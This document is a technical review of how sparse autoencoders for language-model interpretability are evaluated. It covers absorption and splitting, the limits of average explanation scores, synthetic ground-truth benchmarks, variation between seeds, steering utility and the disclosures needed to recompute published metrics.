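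In the structural meaning, specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one latent for fruit. This is close to the opposite of the first meaning, in which a general concept moves into a specific latent, as happens when the S latent does not fire on "short".

Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for this collapse. Let *v* be the direction that all fruits share, and let each fruit have the direction *v* + α*rᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is what sets it apart and α is the size of that difference. Suppose *k* fruits are present at once and every active latent costs λ. One latent per fruit reconstructs the input exactly and costs λ*k*. A single fruit latent costs only λ but loses the differences, which adds an error of α²*k*. The single latent is at least as cheap when

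$$\lambda\ge\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2, or 0.375. The table gives the total loss below and above this threshold, including for a dictionary that keeps the shared direction and each difference in separate latents.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Error | Cost if λ = 0.3 | Cost if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per fruit | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
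| One latent for fruit | 1 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| One for fruit and one per difference | 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

A person would probably find the last dictionary clearest, but it always has a higher loss than the dictionary with one latent per fruit. In the first row, each fruit's latent already contains the direction *v*, just as the "short" latent contains the S direction. So a dictionary below the threshold avoids the structural kind of absorption but may have a lot of the kind that Chanin and colleagues measure.

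The formula has no finite threshold when *k* is 1, because a latent for the one fruit present always gives a lower loss. This limits how much the formula can explain about individual words, which rarely name two fruits at once.

On artificial data, directly comparing losses put the switch within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra. The TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained switched about where predicted in 12 of 16 settings.

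The first test on a real model did not support the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, across 50 families of nouns in Pythia-160M, members would share the same most active latent more often where the estimated threshold was lower. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or below and found +0.41. Family size explains much of the result. If every member has its own top latent, the most common latent still accounts for 25% of a family of four but only 10% of a family of ten. The estimated threshold is also higher for small families, because it uses family size in place of *k*. Correcting for family size reduced the correlation to +0.14.

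They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. They fixed this measure before applying it to new families, where it gave correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. These results support the structural prediction in one small model, though the method of finding the shared direction differed between the two layers, and the effect was weaker in layer 9 and absent in layer 3. The measure does not measure how often a latent fails to activate on cases it should cover, so it cannot validate a published absorption rate.

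### Whether splitting is a defect

Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily harmful. Separate latents for capital and lowercase L are easy to recognise, and some users may prefer them to a single latent. Jin and colleagues are more critical. In their view, if "mathematics" splits into topics such as "algebra" and "geometry", the dictionary may hide the general concept that the model uses, and variations of that concept may take up latents that could have represented new ones.

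The right view depends on how someone wants to use the dictionary. Someone who wants to detect mathematics can combine the narrower latents if their descriptions make them easy to find. Absorption is harder to repair because someone looking for words that start with S wouldn't think to include a latent described as "the word short".

Calling a split a defect also assumes that one level of detail is right. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and found no standard set of units shared by all of them. If no such set exists, a splitting count measures how much the dictionary's units differ from the concept the tester happened to choose. The two L latents count as a split if that concept is "starts with L", but not if it is "starts with a capital L".

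Even the claim that a latent in one dictionary corresponds to one in another depends on the definition of similarity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three: whether the latents have the same decoder direction, fire on the same inputs, or change the model's output in the same way. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. For firing, they use

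$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

Suppose a latent in a small dictionary splits into four in a larger one. All five have the same decoder direction, but each of the four accounts for a quarter of the original's activity, and no two of them fire together. Each part has a direction similarity of 1 with the original and a firing similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5. The four parts have a firing similarity of 0 with one another. Their effect similarity is also 0, because that measure compares effects on the same inputs.

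Suvorikova and colleagues also show how comparing two dictionaries could reveal absorption without labelled concepts. They match latents by their firing and weight each by its average squared activation. If a specific latent in one dictionary has absorbed 10% of the weight that a general latent has in the other, the best match assigns 90% of the general latent's weight to its general counterpart and 10% to the specific latent. The proof covers an idealised case with two latents in each dictionary, whereas a full dictionary has thousands of candidate matches for each latent. The method also only shows absorption relative to another dictionary that has less of it.

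Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some splitting is unavoidable in ordinary SAEs because certain features need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the months form a ring in the activations. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. If only one latent can fire at a time, the dictionary needs many directions to stay close to every point on the ring. With *N* evenly spaced lines through the centre, the largest error, as a share of the ring's radius, is

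$$\sin\frac{\pi}{2N}$$

Keeping it below 10% takes 16 lines, and keeping it below 5% takes 32. If two latents can fire together, two perpendicular lines are enough for an exact reconstruction. An ordinary latent can't go below zero and so covers only half a line, which doubles all these numbers. For a feature that needs *d* directions when only *k* latents can fire, and *k* is less than *d*, the number grows at least in proportion to

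$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

as the permitted error ε shrinks. In such cases, a high splitting count may reveal something about the shape of the model's feature, and retraining the same kind of SAE may not remove it.

### Methods that lower the rates

Several designs aim to reduce absorption in the sense of skipped cases. A Matryoshka SAE requires small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. If the smallest part has an S latent but no latent for "short", the S latent has to fire on "short" too. C²R instead adds a penalty for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. The penalty depends on the L2 norm of each latent's activations over a batch of tokens. A latent that fires at strength 1 on four tokens has a norm of √4 = 2. If two latents cover two of those tokens each, their norms add up to √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The C²R penalty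 is therefore higher for the split version, while an ordinary sparsity penalty is the same in both cases.

Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active at a time. In the table, fidelity measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace its activations. A perfect score is 1.

| SAE | Absorption | Latents per letter | Explanation score | Fidelity |
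|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

The average explanation scores are the same to three decimal places, while absorption varies by a factor of five. This is strong evidence that absorption rates contain information that explanation scores lack. The splitting figures show much less. BatchTopK used about 28.5 latents for the 26 letters and C²R used about 27, a difference no larger than the variation between BatchTopK's training runs.

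Jin and colleagues favour C²R over the Matryoshka design because it preserves reconstruction better, but the fidelity gap is only about 0.003, and the Matryoshka SAEs had roughly half the absorption of C²R. C²R produced more distinct latents. The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's averaged 0.10 with C²R, 0.19 with Matryoshka and 0.33 with BatchTopK.

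The C²R experiments also show that a worse dictionary can have a better absorption rate. C²R normally penalises a latent only together with its nearest neighbour, and only to the extent that the two point in similar directions. Removing either restriction sharply reduced absorption but also worsened reconstruction and made the latents' directions more similar.

SASA's lower absorption also came with worse results on other measures. On GPT-2 with an L0 of 120, it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than the standard designs, scoring 98.7% against 99.6% or more. Its explanation score was 83%, compared with 86–88% for the others, perhaps because one description cannot easily cover a group of related concepts. A developer who chose by explanation score would have rejected the design with the least absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi also report a large improvement on Mistral-7B, from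 17.0% full absorption to 4.4%, but they compared SASA with a published SAE that had twice as many latents and an L0 of 285 instead of 80. Those differences may account for some of the improvement.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent can have a parent, and it may fire only when its parent does:

$$h_i^*=h_i\cdot\mathbf{1}\!\left[h^*_{\text{parent}(i)}>0\right]$$

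If the S latent is the parent of the "short" latent, the "short" latent can fire only when the S latent also fires. On GPT-2, with an L0 between 32 and 80, the Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than either. But they had many more dead latents, because a latent whose parent rarely fires has little chance to learn. A design based on matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but the most absorption and splitting.

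Cao and colleagues also warn that two latents do not necessarily form a hierarchy just because one fires whenever the other does. One of their latents responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words would count as its child if firing were the only test. Another latent fires on 20% of tokens, with no recognisable meaning, and appears to be the parent of many unrelated latents. They therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to point towards the child's concept.

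The evidence on Matryoshka SAEs is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found that they had the least absorption on Gemma, and Cao and colleagues found that they had less than TopK on GPT-2. But Dalili and Mahdavi, also using GPT-2, found higher mean absorption on letters in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK at all three dictionary sizes and all three sparsity levels. Differences in L0 and in which absorption rate is used may explain part of the conflict. At an L0 of 60, which is within the range Cao and colleagues tested, Dalili and Mahdavi's Matryoshka SAEs had lower full absorption than TopK at every dictionary size. At L0s of 120 and 240, they had higher mean and full absorption than TopK.

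## Whether averages over latents describe the whole dictionary

An explanation score describes one latent, but developers publish the average over a few hundred or a thousand of them. It is tempting to reason that most of the sampled latents have accurate descriptions, so most latents in the dictionary do, so the dictionary gives a good account of what the model represents. Going from the sample to the other live latents is safe if the sample is random, since an average over 1,000 latents barely changes between draws. Going from the latents to the model is not safe, because it swaps one average for another. For *n* latents with scores *sᵢ* and a model with *m* features,

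$$\text{mean score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{f=1}^{m}c_f$$

where *c_f* is 1 if some latent matches feature *f* and 0 otherwise. A feature without a latent lowers the coverage but does not enter the mean score at all. Without a list of the model's features, researchers can compute only the mean.

### Two dictionaries with the same average

Suppose a model has eight features: French text, dates, threats, passwords, computer code, legal terms, insults and chemical names. Two dictionaries have four latents each.

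| Dictionary A | Score | Dictionary B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.95 | French text | 0.90 |
| Dates | 0.90 | Words in French | 0.85 |
| Threats | 0.80 | French sentences | 0.85 |
| Passwords | 0.75 | Text written in French | 0.80 |
| **Mean** | **0.85** | **Mean** | **0.85** |

Dictionary A covers half of the features, while dictionary B covers one in eight because B's four latents are near duplicates. Every description in B is accurate, so more careful scoring would not reveal B's low coverage. Deleting the latent for passwords from A would raise A's mean score to 0.88 but lower its coverage.

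The mean also gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose 90% of a dictionary's latents are rare and score 0.90, while the other 10% are common and score 0.50. The mean is 0.86. If the common latents account for 80% of all firings, the average weighted by firings is 0.58. The weighted average is more useful for explaining the model's typical activity. It would be a poor choice for someone looking for threats, though, since a latent for threats might account for one firing in a million.

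Rare latents may also be less reliable than their scores suggest. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some latents in TopK SAEs seem easy to interpret from the examples that activate them most strongly, but stop firing when those examples are reworded. These failures are concentrated in rare latents.

### Recovering known features

With artificial activations, researchers know the features and can measure coverage directly. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, as described earlier, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered 43% of the 3,200 features and the other three recovered 7–9%. For each true feature **f**, they looked for the latent whose decoder direction *dⱼ* was closest:

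$$\text{recovery}(f)=\max_j\;\cos(f,d_j)$$

In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given feature, so only much higher values show that the SAE has found the feature.

The features' frequencies explain how a dictionary can miss so many of them. The most common feature was present in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, with the logarithms of the frequencies spread evenly in between. Under this distribution, the most common share *q* of the features accounts for roughly

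$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

of all firings. That gives 55% of firings for the top 8% of features and 99% for the top 43%. Features had the same typical strength whether they were common or rare, so a dictionary could lack the rarer 57% entirely and lose only about 1% of the explained variance. Explained variance is an average over tokens, and rare features hardly affect it.

This does not explain why the other three designs explained as much variance as TopK. The features they recovered account for only about 55% of firings, so these designs must have reconstructed much of the rest using directions that match no feature closely. This is clearer in the easier setting, where all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in that setting, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8.

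TopK's success in this test does not show that it is the best choice for a language model. On Gemma's activations, partly random versions of TopK came about as close to the fully trained version as they did for other designs, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage in the test was an artefact of the simple set-up. The features in that set-up were also independent of one another, unlike real features.

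### A larger test with related features

*SynthSAEBench* adds such relationships. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent can be present at a time. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

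The benchmark's matching score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible. With *L* latents and *N* features, it is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}}|d_j\cdot f_i|$$

where all directions have length 1. The sum has only 4,096 pairs, so the 12,288 features left without a partner do not lower the score. A dictionary containing exact copies of 4,096 features would get a perfect 1 while lacking three quarters of the features. Even where the truth is known, then, the standard score measures how good the latents are and not how much of the model they cover.

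The other main score treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best. It then averages the latents' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Several latents may have the same best match, so duplicates do not necessarily lower the average. The benchmark therefore also reports uniqueness, the number of different best matches divided by the number of latents. In the earlier example, dictionary A would have a uniqueness of 1 and dictionary B would have 0.25.

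Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, but their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate. As in the spelling tests on Gemma, raising L0 made the latents miss fewer cases but fire on more inputs where the feature was absent.

SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose their active latents one after another, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more of the variance but matched the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit the overlap. A developer who measured only explained variance would have seen this as an improvement.

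Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four designs. They used a different recovery measure and different training settings, and either could explain the conflict. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on recovery, so reconstruction is sometimes a good guide to which dictionary is better. But the Matryoshka SAE still explained 77% of the variance, which someone without the true features could easily have taken for a good result.

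### Which benchmarks track the truth

Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* to check sparse probing and two other SAEBench tests. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether classifiers for related classes still work. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC across 35 trained SAEs. "Inside" means the 4,096 most common features, which the dictionary should have learned, and "outside" means the rest.

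| Test | Latents used or deleted | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

A good test should have a high correlation inside and a near-zero correlation outside. Sparse probing comes closest, especially for concepts that combine two or three features, such as "the letter L", which might combine a capital and a lowercase L. Targeted probe perturbation meets neither condition at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal works at its usual setting of 10 latents, but at 500 the better dictionaries tend to score lower.

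Sparse probing helps judge coverage because it starts from a list of concepts. If the dictionary has no latent for a listed concept, the probing score can drop, whereas an average over latents cannot show the gap. But the score may not drop. When Chanin made the features fire more often or vary more in strength, the outside correlation for single features rose to about 0.7. A probe can apparently detect a feature that has no latent by using the latents for features that tend to occur with it.

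Chanin also tested whether the scores can separate real dictionaries. The first group contained four deliberately different SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Chanin scored them repeatedly during training and computed

$$\text{signal-to-noise}=\frac{\text{spread between the SAEs' average scores}}{\text{fluctuation between snapshots of one SAE}}$$

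The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, between 5.4 and 6.6 for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and 1.8 for the explanation score. Chanin compares choosing a winner from one snapshot at such low ratios to flipping a coin. That seems too pessimistic for a ratio of 1.8, because if the noise is normal, two SAEs a typical distance apart would be ranked correctly about 96% of the time. But Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so the ratio leaves out differences between training runs, and many published comparisons involve SAEs much more alike than these four.

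The second group was the Matryoshka variants described earlier, which differed by more than noise on few measures. The rankings of these variants by different measures had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 in the first group. Even the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated, at −0.4.

### What remains unknown about explanation scores

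The ground-truth test does not include explanation scores because artificial features have no meaning to describe, so nobody knows whether dictionaries with higher explanation scores match the true features better. The relationship might be strong, or it might flatten near the top, as it does for sparse probing on single features. It might also reverse under some settings, as it does for spurious correlation removal.

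The indirect evidence is mixed. Chanin found that explanation scores rise steadily during training and are clearly lower for an SAE with random weights, as one would expect of a useful measure. But when Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma SAE, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction, the average score stayed at 0.790. A measure of causal editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290, because changing a latent now pushed the model in an unrelated direction.

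MCC would not detect this fault either, because it compares the set of decoder directions with the set of features, and shuffling changes neither set. So even if an explanation score tracked MCC, that would not show that each description belongs to the right direction.

### Whether dictionaries with better scores steer better

Another way to test the scores is to check whether SAEs with higher scores are more useful. One use of an SAE is steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. If a high average explanation score indicates a good dictionary, latents from higher-scoring dictionaries should, on the whole, steer better.

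Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to find out. They combined three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B) with five designs and six levels of sparsity, always with about 16,000 latents. They computed SAEBench's explanation score on 1,000 latents per SAE and steered with 100 of these, chosen at random. For each latent, they tried six strengths on five instructions, kept the best strength and tested it on five others. A language model rated each result from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and read fluently (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean

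$$\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F}$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A latent that fills the text with its concept but ruins the grammar therefore earns nothing.

To compare the two scores, they took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the higher explanation score also steered better. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

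Over 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better explanation score was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation varied a good deal with sparsity:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

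Each column covers only 15 SAEs, and only the value for an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each column also mixes three models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between models rather than between dictionaries. Within single models, τ ranged from 0.22 to 0.46.

The average steering scores were also very low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Most latents are evidently poor for steering, even in dictionaries with good descriptions. Wang and colleagues then raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40 by selecting the latents that had the largest effect on the model's confidence in its most likely next words. A dictionary's average over random latents is therefore weak evidence of how useful its best latents are.

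They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among these selected latents, with a τ of −0.07. Their measurement does not quite support this, because it compares explanation scores with each SAE's percentage gain from selection. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% and still steers better. If dictionaries with higher explanation scores steer better before selection, their percentage gains will tend to be smaller. The result shows that explanation scores do not predict how much selection helps, but it does not settle whether they predict how well the selected latents steer.

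### The same recipe with a different seed

Training the same SAE twice shows directly what one dictionary leaves out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

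By this rule, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. After nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10, and the partner's vague description, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. A developer who used the second seed would have published a dictionary without the citation latent, and its average score would not have shown the loss.

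The two Pythia dictionaries together contain about 1.58 × 32,768, or 52,000, latents that are distinct under this rule. Two SAEs may divide the same part of the activations into different latents, so this count doesn't show that each dictionary misses more than half of what the model represents.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds evidence for this. Its researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and computed how often each latent of one SAE reappears in the others:

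$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{other SAEs with a decoder direction at least 0.7 similar}}{95}$$

The average overlap was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents reappeared almost every time, and about 10% almost never did. The overlap was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, which may be partly because the matching rule was looser (it ignores the encoder), the model was different, and the dictionary was smaller.

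The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation. They also contributed little to the reconstruction. When the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, more than enough to offset the difference in frequency, the reconstruction still worsened much less than when they deleted the stable ones. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the group occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run.

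An artificial example with 100 features shows how this can happen. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs found them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and latents for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE divided the plane differently. This weakens the objection about seeds, because a dictionary can represent the right region without containing any particular latent. The researchers don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way, and whether a dictionary has a latent for a specific concept still depends on the seed.

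When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a random version of itself, SAEs still achieved high detection scores, but their stable latents mostly disappeared. High reappearance is therefore some evidence that an SAE has found structure that the model learned, but it does not fully measure quality. Basic ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, yet with about 60 active latents they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. Latents could also reappear because an SAE makes the same mistake in every run.

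### The case for reading several measures together

Defenders of these statistics can fairly reply that nobody offers an average explanation score as sufficient proof that a dictionary is good. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's measures into one score. Despite finding these faults, Chanin still recommends that researchers report explanation scores by default, alongside reconstruction, sparse probing and a test of causal editing. The measures fail in different ways. Causal editing detects a shuffled decoder that explanation scores miss, and sparse probing can reveal some missing concepts.

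The average correlation of 0.44 between measures on very different dictionaries supports this reply. If each measure reflected its own quirks, their rankings should not agree that much. But this evidence is weak because it comes from only four SAEs, and many of the 30 measures are the same test with a different number of latents. Agreement in ranking also doesn't help an outsider who receives one dictionary with one set of scores, because they have no other dictionaries to compare it with.

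Using several measures reduces the coverage problem but doesn't solve it. Even the 113-dataset version of sparse probing tests few concepts compared with the tens of thousands of latents in a typical dictionary, and someone had to think of each concept beforehand. Explained variance doesn't require a list of concepts, but a dictionary can lack all sufficiently rare features without a visible drop in explained variance.

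## What a checkable disclosure would contain

An outsider with one dictionary and one set of scores can at least try to recompute the scores. Success depends on what the developer publishes with them, and recent releases leave out a good deal.

### What recent releases publish

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 with careful figures for some measures and none for others. McDougall and colleagues report L0 and the variance left unexplained, as well as how much worse the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. They computed these on about 2.1 million tokens, after removing special tokens such as the marker that starts a text. They also plot how often latents fire over about 51 million tokens, and show scores from a detection-style test for one of the five models.

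The text of their paper omits the scorer's name, the number of latents scored, the dead fraction, and any absorption or splitting rate. According to the forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which earlier studies had found to reduce absorption. This is a reason to expect a low absorption rate, but it is no substitute for measuring these dictionaries, especially since the GPT-2 results on Matryoshka SAEs conflict.

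*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models with two SAEs per layer, which makes 544 dictionaries. It reports that almost all of them have "a negligible number of dead features", but gives no count, threshold or number of tokens and does not identify the exceptions. According to Alibaba Cloud, the training used half a billion tokens from the models' own in-house pretraining data. The Qwen team also discarded activations with extremely large norms, most often from the first token of a text, but gives no cut-off, so anyone recomputing explained variance under the same conditions has to guess which tokens to leave out.

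The release page for *REINS SAE*, a smaller set of dictionaries for two Qwen models, gives dead fractions of 0.60% and 0.33%, reconstruction errors of about 11% and 10%, and an L0 close to 128. It also includes a one-sentence warning against the most likely misreading, that these figures establish what any individual latent means or whether it is safe.

All three releases include the SAEs' weights, so outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Delisle and Tan did this for Gemma Scope 2 and found that the share of variance left unexplained is about 2.1 times as large outside the activations' dominant direction as it is overall. An SAE that leaves 10% of variance unexplained overall would leave about 21% unexplained outside that direction.

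### What an outsider needs to recompute each number

Explained variance requires the SAE's weights, the model, a body of text and a rule for which tokens count. The last item is easy to forget and can change the result completely. Let *w*₁ be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan show that if the SAE rebuilds this direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained}_{\text{total}}\approx(1-w_1)\times\text{unexplained}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

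In their tests this was accurate to within 0.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, *w*₁ is 97% if the first token of each text counts and 3% if it doesn't. Suppose an SAE for such a model leaves 20% of the variance elsewhere unexplained. Its explained variance could correctly be reported as 99.4% with the first tokens or about 81% without them. If the developer also publishes *w*₁, readers can convert one figure into the other without access to the model.

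A paper that reports the fractions of dead and dense latents should state what text and how many tokens they were measured on, and what activation level counts as firing. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it never fires on a held-out set of 5,000 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would probably count as dead. A plot of every latent's firing frequency, like the one for Gemma Scope 2, is more useful than either fraction because readers can apply their own thresholds to it.

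Explanation scores require the longest list of disclosures. To check them, an outsider has to know how the developer chose the latents and the texts, how the code cut the texts into windows, what the prompts were, and which versions of the explainer and scorer the developer used. A small omission can make the check fail. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 latents from Neuronpedia's stored texts. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 when Chen left out the special token that marks the start of a text, and 0.98 when Chen included it. GPT-2 produces very large activations at the first position, and without the token the first real word takes that position and dominates the SAE's output.

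Publishing the exact version of the scoring code is safer than publishing a list of settings, because even an honest description of the settings can be wrong. In delphi, EleutherAI's scoring code, the option to centre the texts on the latent's peak currently does the opposite of what its name suggests. A developer who switched it on and reported "centred" texts would unknowingly mislead readers.

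Commercial scorers raise a further problem because their owners may change or withdraw them. Chen also ran the scorer Jev twice on identical inputs, and fewer than 10% of its predictions for single tokens were exactly the same, although the two sets correlated at 0.995 or above. A recomputed score should therefore only have to come close. Chanin gives a rule for how close. If *s* is the standard deviation of a score over five runs, two single runs differ by more than noise when the gap exceeds

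$$2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

This figure was 0.016 for explanation scores on a large Gemma dictionary, as mentioned earlier. It was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.075 for the part of the causal editing test that measures how often the target fact changes. Readers can do this calculation if a developer runs each test five times and publishes all the results.

The developer can avoid much of the trouble by storing the scorer's answers. OpenAI's 2023 release contains each neuron's description, the test texts, the real activations and every value GPT-4 predicted. Chen recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from these files and matched each one to about 15 decimal places. Neuronpedia's records are less complete. In 112 of the 1,001 runs Chen examined, the score on its website differs from the score recomputed from the stored answers.

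For absorption and splitting, the developer needs to publish the list of concepts, the probes' training examples, the cut-offs and the latents the search selected for each concept. The developer should also say whether it used full or mean absorption.

### When the weights are secret

Publishing only the SAE for a closed model would not help outsiders much. They could compare the latents' directions with one another, but without the model's activations they could not find out when any latent fires.

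If the SAE is also secret, readers can still check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other. For example, L0 limits how many latents can be dense. But most false claims would pass this check.

If the developer released its scoring records, including the descriptions, texts and answers for each sampled latent, an outsider could recompute the average score, give the same items to another scorer, shuffle the descriptions, or look for rules that pass the test without using the descriptions. None of this requires the weights. However, an outsider could not tell from the records whether the activations are real or whether the developer sampled the latents at random. The developer could address the sampling problem by first publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, which would commit it to one dictionary, and then letting an outsider pick the latents.

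Another possibility is a service that accepts text and returns the latents that fire on it. With this, readers could count firings, compute explanation scores and measure how often a latent misses cases it should cover. They would also need the activations and their reconstructions to compute explained variance, and the decoder directions to compute SAEBench's absorption rates.

### Three proposals

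van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check, which a developer runs before drawing conclusions from explanation scores. The developer repeats the test several times and changes one thing, by default the random draw of texts. The scores pass if they meet two conditions. The intraclass correlation has to be at least 0.5, and the latents with the highest scores have to overlap between runs at least twice as much as chance would predict. If *A* and *B* are the top latents in two runs, the overlap is

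$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The first condition is hard to meet. With the default version of the check, all four kinds of score in their own experiments fell below 0.5 on both models. The second condition can be very lenient. Two random sets of ten latents drawn from 250 have an average *J* of about 0.021. If two runs share only one of their top ten latents, *J* is 1/19, or about 0.053. That is about two and a half times the chance average, so the result passes.

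The check also concerns individual latents more than the whole dictionary, so detection scores failed it even though their averages were steady. The averages from each run are more relevant to a claim about the whole dictionary, and the developer will already have them. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items: the body of text, the number of activating examples and how the developer selected them, the number of random draws, the name and version of the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Each item matches something they varied or measured. They never varied the scorer, and the checklist does not include it.

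The checklist also has no entry for how the developer chose the latents, so two developers could fill it in identically after scoring quite different parts of the same dictionary. In the paper's own data, requiring exactly ten activating examples removed 51% of the latents for Apertus-8B. The choice of text matters too, since 258 of the Pythia latents fired at least once on one collection but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

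The protocol by Korznikov and colleagues adds null baselines. A developer with a new SAE design also trains the three partly random versions described earlier and reports the gap between them and the new SAE on each measure that supports the claim. The developer uses several random seeds where feasible, and there is no overall pass or fail. The random directions for the frozen decoder should come from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, a choice that made that baseline harder to beat on explained variance in the main tests.

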